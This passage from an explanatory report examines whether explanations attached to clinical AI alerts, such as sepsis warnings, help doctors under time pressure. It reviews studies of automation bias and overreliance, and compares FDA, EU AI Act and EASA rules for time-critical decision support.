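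For sepsis alerts, the weights are the other way round. The earlier calculation put the loss from unnecessary antibiotics at 20 and the loss from a missed case of sepsis at 80, so a missed case counts four times as much. With those weights, the same explanations increase the total harm from 28 units (12 + 4 × 4) to 40 (8 + 8 × 4). A hospital should choose the weights before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to pick ones that favour a system it has already bought.

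The weights also affect the accuracy-time trade-off. If the explanation adds 10 seconds to each decision, the doctors spend an extra 1,000 seconds over 100 cases and gain no accuracy. With the five-to-one weights, the explanation prevents 16 units of harm over those cases, or about one unit per extra minute.

Accuracy also depends on how often the AI is wrong in the test. If doctors followed and rejected advice at the same rates, but the AI were right in 90 cases out of 100, they would be correct 89.5% of the time without explanations and 87% with them. If the AI were right in only 50 cases, the figures would be 67.5% and 75%. Researchers often add wrong recommendations so that they have enough to measure overreliance, but this can make an explanation look more useful than it would be in practice. The hospital can correct for this by measuring how often doctors reject correct advice and how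 often they follow wrong advice, then weighting the two rates by how often it expects the AI to be right and wrong on its own wards.

The correction works only if doctors treat the AI's advice in the test as they would at work. If they learn after each case whether the AI was right, they will soon notice that it makes more mistakes than usual and start to distrust it, so it is better to give them the results at the end.

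### The need for a group with unexplained advice

A test that compares explained advice with no advice can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the recommendation. In *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*, Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) compared explained advice with both no advice and unexplained advice. Their participants acted as recruiters and judged whether 16 job applicants met a list of criteria. Half of the applicants did, and the simulated AI's advice was right for 75% of the 16. Some participants also saw an explanation that coloured the words in each résumé by their importance to the AI.

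In one experiment, 328 students had 60 seconds to review each résumé. Many felt rushed, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 143 students and no time limit.

| Correct decisions | No advice | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-second limit | 70.6% | 73.7% | 74.4% |
| No limit | 72.7% | 72.8% | 73.6% |

Under the time limit, only the students who received advice with an explanation did significantly better than those who received no advice, by 3.8 percentage points. But students who received the advice alone did nearly as well, and adding the explanation had no significant effect. Without the advice-only group, the researchers might have credited the whole gain to the explanation.

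Explanations brought no significant benefit without the time limit either, so a lack of time can't be the only reason they failed. The two experiments don't show whether the limit changed the effect of explanations, because the researchers did not randomly assign students to the timed and untimed experiments. After wrong advice, explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about a quarter in the timed experiment and lowered the odds by a quarter in the untimed one, but both differences could be due to chance.

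A third experiment, with 320 students, replaced the coloured words with a bar for each criterion, green if the applicant met it fully and red if not. The researchers expected students to notice when, for example, every bar was green but the AI had rejected the applicant. Even this simpler explanation did not significantly improve decisions. Students given wrong advice without an explanation were less confident than students given no advice, but those given wrong advice with an explanation were more confident. A doctor who is wrongly confident may be slower to reconsider when new results arrive, so a test should record confidence as well as decisions.

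### Enough cases where the AI is wrong

The hospital can't measure overreliance unless its doctors see enough wrong recommendations. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) tested CORONET, a real system that advises whether to admit cancer patients who have COVID-19. In an online questionnaire, 23 doctors, nurses and other health professionals decided what to do with ten invented patients. They saw CORONET's score and recommendation for every patient, and for the last five they also saw a SHAP chart and a plot that compared the patient with earlier ones.

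CORONET was wrong about one patient in each set. It assessed only the severity of COVID-19, but both patients needed admission because of complications related to their cancer treatment. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed the wrong advice when it came without an explanation, and 11 did when it came with one.

Wysocki and colleagues say one benefit of explanations is reducing automation bias, the habit of following a machine without checking it. The evidence for this is weak. The difference is only four people, and the two patients had different complications, one of which may have been easier to recognize. Everyone also saw the explained cases second, after more practice. The comparison would have been fairer if half the participants had seen the first patient with an explanation and the second without, and the other half the reverse.

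A standard formula gives the number of judgements that each group has to make on wrong recommendations:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here p₁ and p₂ are the overreliance rates without and with explanations. The values 1.96 and 0.84 give the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't exist. To detect a fall in overreliance from 60% to 40%, each group needs about 94 such judgements.

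That number is right only if every judgement is independent, but a doctor who follows one wrong alert is more likely to follow another. If each doctor judges m wrong recommendations and the correlation between her judgements is ρ, the hospital has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With five wrong recommendations per doctor and a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 132 judgements, which takes 27 doctors. If each doctor also judges 20 correct recommendations, her 25 cases take about 38 minutes at 90 seconds each.

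Finding 54 doctors can be difficult. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study with paid sessions of about an hour, had 38. A hospital with fewer doctors could show each doctor some patients with explanations and some without, then compare that doctor's two sets of results. But a doctor who learns from one explanation that a seizure raises lactate will remember it when she sees an unexplained alert. This would make the explanation look less useful than it is.

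A small test is even less suited to detecting a change in overall accuracy. In Haag's meta-analysis, the average gain from adding an explanation was 0.09 standard deviations. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 1,900 people in each to detect an effect that small. If a test with 30 doctors shows no significant difference in accuracy, the hospital can't conclude that the two designs are equally good. It should report a confidence interval and check whether the interval includes differences large enough to matter.

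The wrong recommendations should also have different causes. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a paper on AI that judges how far a cancer has spread, reports that the errors radiologists noticed depended on the type of explanation. One type let them check individual lesions but not the logic of the classification. A test of the sepsis explanation could include wrong alerts caused by a seizure, a spoiled blood sample and a missing urine result. If every wrong alert came from a spoiled sample, the hospital would learn little about the other causes.

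### Measuring the time

Wysocki and colleagues also recorded how long participants spent on each patient. The table gives the median times in seconds.

| | Participant agreed with the AI | Participant disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 48 | 61 |
| Recommendation and explanation | 38 | 84 |

When advice came with explanations, people took more than twice as long to disagree with it as to agree, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Compared with unexplained advice, they agreed 10 seconds faster (p = 0.04) and took 23 seconds longer to disagree, though the latter difference was not significant (p = 0.17).

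Wysocki and colleagues suggest that people who agreed may have treated the explanation as confirmation and stopped checking, while those who disagreed thought harder. They acknowledge that practice or boredom could also have made participants faster in the second set. Neither practice nor boredom would explain why participants took longer when they disagreed, although that difference could be due to chance. Participants had no time limit and worked unsupervised, and nine spent less than six minutes in total on the ten patients.

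The deadline matters most when a doctor disagrees with the AI. With explanations, half of the disagreements took longer than 84 seconds, so many would exceed a 90-second limit. A designer who looked only at the total time for each set of five patients would overlook this, because the total did not differ significantly with explanations. The hospital should report times separately for agreement and disagreement, along with the share of decisions that doctors finish before the deadline.

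Under a strict deadline, total decision time may not show the effect of an explanation at all. If every doctor uses the full 90 seconds, those with and without explanations take equally long, but those with explanations may have spent less time on the man's chart. The test therefore has to record what doctors look at as well as when they decide.

In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye tracking to study 19 intensive care doctors in a simulated hospital room with a mannequin, a monitor and a paper chart. An experimenter played the nurse and asked for doses of fluid and noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. Doctors often prescribe both for sepsis. After choosing the doses, the doctors saw a fictional AI's recommendation on a large screen beside four explanations, including similar past cases and the importance of each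 input. They could then change their doses. Glasses with three cameras recorded where they looked.

The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times per scenario when the recommendation was unsafe, compared with 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the difference came from looking at the recommendation itself. The average for each explanation rose from 75 to 94, but this increase was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out a real increase. The doctors' final noradrenaline doses were much further from the AI's recommended doses when its advice was unsafe, but their fluid doses were about equally far from the AI's in both cases.

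These results don't support the idea that doctors turn to explanations when they suspect bad advice. However, every doctor saw all four explanations at once, so nobody knows how they would have reacted to just one or none. The scenarios lasted 5.4 minutes on average, much longer than the 90 seconds for the sepsis alert. Eye tracking can't show what a doctor understood. She may look at a chart for ten seconds because it is useful or because it confuses her, so the hospital has to compare her gaze with her decision.

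### Making the limit realistic

A time limit may have little effect if people can finish comfortably within it. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 hospital doctors in Vienna had four hours to assess 59 critically ill patients from paper records. They estimated each patient's chance of survival, saw an AI's estimate, and then gave a final estimate. They also decided whether the patient should go to intensive care or receive palliative care. The AI gave the same estimate with or without an explanation, which was a chart of the most influential factors.

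Laxar and colleagues measured how far the doctors moved towards the AI's estimate:

$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{AI's estimate}}$$

A doctor who first estimates 40%, sees 70% and settles on 50% has moved a third of the way, so the weight is 0.33. The median weight was 0.31 with explanations and 0.35 without them, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.115). In 30% of cases the doctors didn't change their estimates. In the rest, they typically moved about halfway.

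To put the doctors under stress, the researchers gave them four thick binders and reminded them of the time limit. But the typical doctor finished in three hours, an hour early, after spending about three minutes on each patient, so the results may not apply to a limit that forces people to skip something. The researchers also generated the values in the explanation chart at random, and some doctors questioned what it showed. An accurate chart might have had a different effect. Weight on advice also doesn't measure whether a doctor was right to change her estimate, so the experiment can't show whether explanations reduced overreliance.

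People may also hurry more than a limit requires. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave a first answer, saw an AI's advice, and then gave a final answer. One group saw no explanation, another saw highlighted words, and a third saw reasons written by ChatGPT. Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three conditions. In the ordinary condition, a correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus. In the second, a mistake also lost 80 cents. In the third, a correct answer earned the bonus only if it came within 30 seconds.

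People took about 30 seconds per review in the ordinary condition but only 20 when they had a 30-second limit. At Brysbaert's average reading speed, the reviews alone would take 11 to 30 seconds to read, depending on their length, so some people had almost no time for the explanation. One participant admitted to simply accepting the AI's decision in the timed cases.

Haduong and Smith separately measured how often people with a wrong first answer corrected it after right advice and how often people with a right first answer kept it after wrong advice. Without time pressure, the written reasons improved both rates, but the time limit significantly reduced both for people who saw them. Highlighted words also worked less well under the limit. For people without explanations, time pressure hardly affected the use of right advice but made them worse at resisting wrong advice. Overall accuracy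 fell only slightly under the time limit, so measuring it alone would have revealed little of these changes.

This is the most direct evidence here that a time limit can remove the benefit of an explanation, because the same people worked with and without the limit. But the task was unusual. People can detect these fake reviews only about 55% of the time, and the researchers chose reviews so that the AI was right half the time. The written reasons also didn't reflect how the AI had reached its answer. The researchers asked ChatGPT to justify whatever label the AI had given, and it could have justified the opposite label just as readily. The workers had little to check these reasons against, whereas a doctor can check a faithful explanation against a patient's chart.

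Testing the same people with and without a time limit also carries the risk that some will keep hurrying after the limit is removed, as Swaroop and colleagues found. Haduong and Smith randomized the order of the conditions, which spreads this effect across the conditions but doesn't remove it. A hospital can avoid it by testing each doctor under only one time condition.

The kind of time limit matters as much as its length. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathologists and other pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They worked first without AI and then, two weeks later, with it. Each time, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The researchers point out that pathologists' real deadlines come from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown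 on each one.

An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test. In 38 of the 560 estimates with AI, or about 7%, participants had been right on their own but gave a wrong answer after wrong advice. Half of these mistakes came with the countdown, and their average error was 28 percentage points, compared with 19 for those without it. This difference is uncertain with only 19 cases of each kind, but it is still a reason to record the size of mistakes when the answer is a number.

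The 7% isn't directly comparable to the overreliance rates of 40% to 60% in other experiments, because Rosbach and colleagues divided the mistakes by all estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right or the person had already been wrong. In the invented example with 100 cases, the same method would give at most 12% for the group whose overreliance was 60%. Some participants might also have changed their answers after two weeks even without advice, because these estimates vary a lot. A group that made both estimates without AI would have shown how often this happens. The experiment didn't include explanations, so it can't show whether they would have prevented the mistakes.

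A hospital should therefore test explanations under the same kind of time limit its doctors face in practice. For a queue, it can give doctors a stack of cases and a fixed total time, and let them decide how long to spend on each case. For the ambulance, the screen should close after 90 seconds, including the time needed to find the patient's data and enter the order. If the doctor has not answered by then, the hospital should count the default, usually no treatment, as the answer. Leaving out unanswered cases would make a slow explanation look better than it is.

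### Trust and usefulness are not enough

Doctors can value an explanation without using it. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021), seven people with healthcare experience triaged patients in a simulated pandemic. New patients kept arriving, those who waited got sicker, and there were not enough beds. In one round, an AI advised whether to send each patient home, to a ward or to intensive care, and explained its advice.

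The participants said they were under too much time pressure to process the explanations, and one complained that "all that text took too much time to read". Even so, they rated the explanations' usefulness 3.4 out of 5 on average. In another round, the AI made every decision itself, and a participant said that reading one explanation meant missing three other patients.

One participant ignored the explanations because he believed the AI represented other doctors, but the researchers had based its advice on the choices of ten people with no medical expertise. Several participants took a disagreement with the AI as a sign that they should change their decision. Explaining where the advice came from might have helped them more than giving reasons for each case.

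The study is better evidence of how explanations can fail under time pressure than of how often they do. It had seven participants and no round in which they received advice without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations changed any decisions. The participants also had to think aloud, which left them less time to read, and two found the pace unrealistically fast.

The other experiments also give reasons to distrust ratings. Months after the experiment, Laxar and colleagues asked the Vienna doctors how much they had trusted each system. The median rating was 7 out of 10 for the system with explanations and 4 for the one without, although the doctors had given both systems' advice about the same weight. The intensive care doctors in the eye-tracking study rated explanations highly, at 3.2 out of 4, but how useful they rated each type of explanation did not correlate with how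 often they looked at it.

Many studies nonetheless use trust as their main result. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with higher trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* set out to test whether radiologists would use an AI's recommendations more often if they could see its reasoning. But doctors who trust an AI more, or follow it more often, may also follow more of its mistakes. Ratings can show that a label is confusing or that doctors refuse to use a display, but to find out whether the explanation improves decisions, the hospital has to compare the decisions themselves.

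### From lay participants to live care

Researchers can recruit hundreds of lay participants cheaply and assign time limits to them at random. They can use these experiments to test whether a deadline changes how people use advice, and to reject explanations that take too long to read. But lay participants don't know that a seizure can raise lactate, so testing them can't show how often doctors would recognize a seizure as the cause. An explanation that fails with lay people may also still work for someone who knows what to check.

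Experience doesn't always change how advice affects people's decisions. Before they tested explanations, Cecil and colleagues gave the résumé task to 370 students and then to 242 human resources employees, with 45 seconds per résumé. Some got advice from a supposed colleague and others from an AI. After right advice, the students chose correctly 73% of the time and the employees 71%. After wrong advice, the figures were 58% and 56%. However, the employees had only about three years' experience on average, and both groups worked from the same list of criteria, whereas a sepsis diagnosis depends much more on knowledge that isn't on the screen.

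Simulations with real doctors are closer to hospital conditions, but they leave out things that affect how much time a doctor has. Nagendran and colleagues note that their doctors could not watch a patient change over time or discuss the case with a full team. In a real emergency department, a colleague may answer a question faster than an explanation would, or interrupt the doctor while she is reading one. Doctors in a simulation may also check the advice less carefully because they know nobody will die if they are wrong, or more carefully because researchers are watching.

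None of these experiments measured how long clinicians spend on explanations while treating real patients. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* notes that few studies have examined even the broader question of how radiology AI affects doctors and patients in ordinary clinical use. The reading times measured so far are therefore a weak basis for predicting what clinicians will do on a busy evening shift.

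A hospital could measure this itself once a simulation has shown that the explanation is reasonably safe. It could randomly assign doctors to see alerts with or without explanations for several months, and log when each doctor opens an alert, opens further detail and enters an order. An observer would also have to time a sample of the alerts, because logs alone can mislead. Reviewers who didn't know which version a doctor had seen could later judge which patients had sepsis.

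Such a trial would detect changes in overreliance much sooner than changes in missed cases of sepsis. If a doctor gets 30 alerts a shift and 14.5% are correct, as in one test of the Epic model, she sees about 26 wrong alerts and four correct ones. By the sample size formula, and ignoring the correlation between one doctor's decisions, each group would need about four shifts to detect a fall in overreliance from 60% to 40%. Each group would need about 100 shifts to detect a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of correct alerts that doctors reject. A hospital that stopped after the first week could report that explanations had reduced unnecessary treatment without knowing that doctors were missing twice as many cases of sepsis.

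## Meeting the rules for time-critical decisions

Before a company can sell the sepsis alert to hospitals, it has to find out which rules apply. In the United States, a doctor's lack of time can bring a product under medical device regulation, whatever explanation comes with it. Under European aviation guidance, the developer should instead fit the explanation to the time available.

### The four US criteria

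In the United States, software that helps clinicians diagnose or treat disease normally counts as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it. In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act excluded some of this software. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document, a program escapes regulation as a device only if it meets all four of these criteria:

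1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or signals and patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

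The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a corrected version on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows developers how the FDA interprets the law.

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends telling clinicians what the software is for, which data it needs, and how its developers built and tested it. The software should also show relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data. Developers can use other methods that also allow an independent review. But the FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review.

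The FDA bases this on automation bias, which can lead clinicians to follow wrong advice, or to do nothing because the software gave none. In the FDA's view, urgency worsens this bias by leaving too little time to consider other information. An explanation can help only with wrong advice that the software gives. If the model misses a patient with sepsis, the doctor gets no alert and no explanation to check.

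The FDA cites one conference paper from 2004 for its account of automation bias in urgent situations. Later experiments partly support this account, since time pressure increased overreliance among people who saw the AI's advice first, but not in every design. The FDA's conclusion is therefore plausible, but the guidance offers little evidence for it.

### What counts as time-critical

The guidance does not define "time-critical", so developers have to work from examples. The table shows three pairs of similar products. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for the products on the left if they meet the other criteria and only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. It intends to regulate the products on the right.

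| No enforcement intended | Regulated as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a type of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate action |

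The 24 hours in the first example are not a general limit. In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March, FDA official Aneesh Deoras explains that the clinician in this example would not have enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation. He adds that some software that predicts harm within 24 hours could still meet the fourth criterion.

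At a webinar on the previous version of the guidance, Mark Sendak of Duke, the hospital group that introduced Sepsis Watch, asked the FDA how it defined "time-critical" and whether it had a particular number of hours or days in mind. He suggested that developers could train a model to predict events far enough ahead to give clinicians time to read the relevant literature. The FDA replied that there is no single cut-off, because it depends on the disease, the place in the health system and other factors (webinar transcript, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, FDA, 2022).

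Predicting further ahead may not give the clinician more time to review the advice. Even if the sepsis model predicted the disease 12 hours before it developed, a doctor with an ambulance about to arrive would still have only 90 seconds to respond. She could return to the alert later, but only if the hospital had arranged for someone to remind her or take over the case. A developer who relies on a longer warning period should check how soon clinicians act on the warnings.

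The FDA also uses "time-critical" more narrowly than researchers who apply it to any decision whose outcome gets worse with delay. The legal question is whether the clinician can review the advice before she has to act. Although delay can harm a patient with cancer, the FDA treats software that ranks chemotherapy drugs as not time-critical because it expects the doctor to have enough time to assess the clinical studies behind the ranking.

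### What changed after 2022

In the 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions failed both the third and fourth criteria. The FDA reasoned that such software did more than support a recommendation and that clinicians could not review its advice in time.

The January 2026 revision removed the restriction from the third criterion. The National Law Review reported that the 6 January version still mentioned it there at least once, possibly by mistake. The 29 January version no longer does. Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm in the slides for the March briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that the FDA now considers urgency only under the fourth criterion.

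This change alone doesn't exempt any time-critical software, because software that fails even one criterion isn't exempt. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) likewise concludes that the revision as a whole is not a fundamental move towards deregulation. But the change does clarify why the FDA regulates time-critical software. A developer who wants an exemption for urgent advice now has to show that clinicians have time to review it.

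### The rule applied to the sepsis alert

The sepsis alert clearly fails two of the criteria. The guidance gives the example of software that analyses a patient's medical information to detect a life-threatening condition, "such as stroke or sepsis", and alerts a health professional. The FDA explained in March that this software fails the third and fourth criteria because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision.

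The FDA generally accepts single laboratory results and occasional vital signs as medical information. But in another example, software that analyses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to detect deterioration fails the first two criteria as well, because the FDA treats the repeated measurements as a pattern instead. A sepsis model that tracks a patient's pulse every hour could therefore fail all four criteria, while one that uses a single reading could fail only two, though both would be devices.

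The company should therefore plan for FDA review from the start. It can't avoid the review by adding or shortening an explanation, or by calling the alert a recommendation. The designer can focus on what helps the doctor in her 16 seconds instead of on satisfying the fourth criterion.

Some of the FDA's advice for unregulated software is still useful. To avoid information overload, the agency recommends putting what is most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available, as a layered display does. It also recommends showing missing, corrupted or unexpected data. For the man with the seizure, that could mean "No urine result" or a warning that his blood sample was two hours old. The guidance does not cover the requirements for software that counts as a device, so following this advice does not guarantee that the FDA will clear the alert.

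Other parts of the same product may face fewer requirements. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, if only one option is appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The company could offer this software separately from the alert. But if it told doctors to use both within the same 90 seconds, the antibiotic recommendation might become time-critical too. The FDA's answers in March suggest that use in an emergency department would not be enough to make it time-critical.

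A hospital might also prefer a familiar point score for legal reasons. At the 2022 webinar, Sophia Bessias of Duke asked about risk scores based on clinical consensus, including scores for urgent decisions. FDA official Jessica Paulsen replied that the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for simple calculations that clinicians routinely use, such as scores from clinical guidelines, under a separate policy. A program that only adds up a patient's NEWS points may therefore need less regulatory work than a model with 40 inputs. But if the program used the total to raise a sepsis alarm, it would resemble the FDA's example of a regulated device.

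### Information and oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, sets duties for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for their deployers, such as hospitals, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must also supply concise, complete, correct and clear instructions.

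These instructions must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could create risks to health. Where applicable, they must also describe how the system can provide information that helps explain its output. For the sepsis alert, the instructions could warn that a seizure or an old blood sample may raise the lactate reading. The doctor could learn this in training instead of reading it during her 90 seconds. Article 13 does not expressly require a separate explanation with every alert.

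Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor how it works
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or override the output, or decide not to use the system
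- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Neither article mentions how long someone has to read an explanation or make a decision. But Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A provider could reasonably treat a 90-second deadline as part of that context, because a doctor who has no time to interpret an alert can't oversee the system effectively. Making the doctor aware of automation bias doesn't give her more time to resist it.

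Providers have longer to prepare than the original Act allowed. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an article in the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, including triage of emergency patients. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices that need outside assessment. The company would therefore need to establish why its sepsis alert counts as high-risk to know which deadline applies.

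### Explanations for pilots and air traffic controllers

In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to decide when the user will get an explanation, taking into account the urgency of the situation, the user's needs and the effect on the operation. The paper covers Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which work together with them.

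The amount of detail must also suit the situation. An experienced controller planning traffic 20 minutes ahead may want to compare several reasons for a suggested route. A pilot who has to turn within seconds may need only the instruction. EASA asks developers to consider the task, the circumstances, the user's expertise and their general trust in the system. Users should also be able to request more detail when they need it.

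In a hypothetical example, an AI system predicts that two aircraft will come too close in four minutes and suggests a new heading for one of them. With the suggestion, the system could show the controller the other aircraft's path and the expected distance between the two. If it detected the problem only 30 seconds ahead, it could show the heading immediately and the reasons afterwards. The developer would have to justify both arrangements instead of using the same explanation every time.

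TCAS already works in a similar way, since pilots get the background in training and from the display before they hear the instruction.

The concept paper is non-binding guidance, but EASA is developing formal specifications based on it, according to the agency's plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) reports that EASA published the proposed specifications for comment on 10 November 2025. The specifications respond to the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14.

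That proposal sets out a general framework. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. EASA describes the specifications as a proposal, so developers can use them to prepare but not as final requirements.

### Whether a quick explanation should earn an exemption

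Critics of the FDA's approach can point out that the fourth criterion in the law mentions independent review but not time. Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) observes that the 2022 guidance added conditions that are not in the law. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy said in April 2024 that the guidance departed unacceptably from the Cures Act. Both criticisms concern the 2022 version and are not limited to urgency.

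The FDA's answer is reasonable because reviewing a recommendation takes time, but its assumption that the time will almost always be too short is harder to defend. Suppose one company's sepsis alert shows only a score, while another's includes the 22-word explanation, which a doctor can read in six seconds and check in ten. Both are devices under the guidance, and the second company gets no credit for making its recommendation easier to check.

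The doctor could also do much of the review in advance. Suppose the company needed 600 words to describe the model's purpose, training data and test results. At an average reading speed of 238 words a minute, she would need about two and a half minutes to read them, which she could not do during an alert. She could read them in training instead, and would then have to read only the information about the patient at the bedside. The FDA already allows developers to put the description of the model in the product's labelling.

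This argument would be stronger with better evidence that people can check an explanation in seconds. Clear paths helped people notice wrong answers in large mazes, but the participants were not clinicians and had no deadline. When Haduong and Smith gave online workers 30 seconds to judge a hotel review, written reasons lost much of their benefit. None of the experiments described earlier shows that a short explanation lets doctors reject wrong sepsis alerts within 90 seconds, so automatically exempting short explanations would depend on an effect that nobody has demonstrated.

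The FDA's approach has a similar weakness when the decision is not urgent. The fourth criterion depends on whether the software is intended to make a review possible, which doesn't guarantee that clinicians carry one out. In the FDA's chemotherapy example, the developer provides full reports of the clinical studies and a summary of each study's strength. An oncologist may have days to read this material but never open it. Spillner and colleagues' participants often spent less than five seconds on an explanation even without a deadline.

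Usability tests could provide some of the missing evidence. The FDA may ask for them if it is unclear whether software meets the fourth criterion, but gives no specific recommendations on what kind of test would be enough. If a test under the real deadline showed that an explanation reliably helped doctors reject wrong alerts without rejecting many correct ones, the FDA would have better grounds for an exception.

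Until then, outside review is the safer choice for sepsis alerts. It takes time and money, and patients may wait longer for a useful product. But an exemption could allow an inaccurate model into hospitals because its explanation was easy to read. Even a doctor who checks every alert can't use the explanation to find the patients the model has missed.

### Outside review and the design of the explanation

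The three sets of rules deal with lack of time in different ways.

| Source | Effect of having little time | What the developer still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance | Urgent software counts as a device, so the product needs outside oversight | Which explanation would help the clinician |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | No specific effect, though oversight has to suit the context of use | Whether the deadline allows effective oversight |
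| EASA concept paper | The developer has to adapt the timing and detail of the explanation | How many seconds the user needs |

The FDA's approach protects patients even if doctors ignore the explanation, because the agency can examine the safety and effectiveness of the whole product. But designers can't tell from the FDA's decision to regulate an alert whether to show three reasons or 40. EASA's approach requires designers to decide how much to show, although an explanation that arrives on time can still be wrong or useless.

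Before buying the sepsis alert, a hospital could require both evidence of FDA clearance and a timing plan like the one EASA describes. The plan would specify what doctors learn in training, what appears in the first six seconds, what they can open on request, and what a review team sees after the shift. The company would also have to show how it measured the 16 seconds and what happens when an interruption takes up 15 of them.
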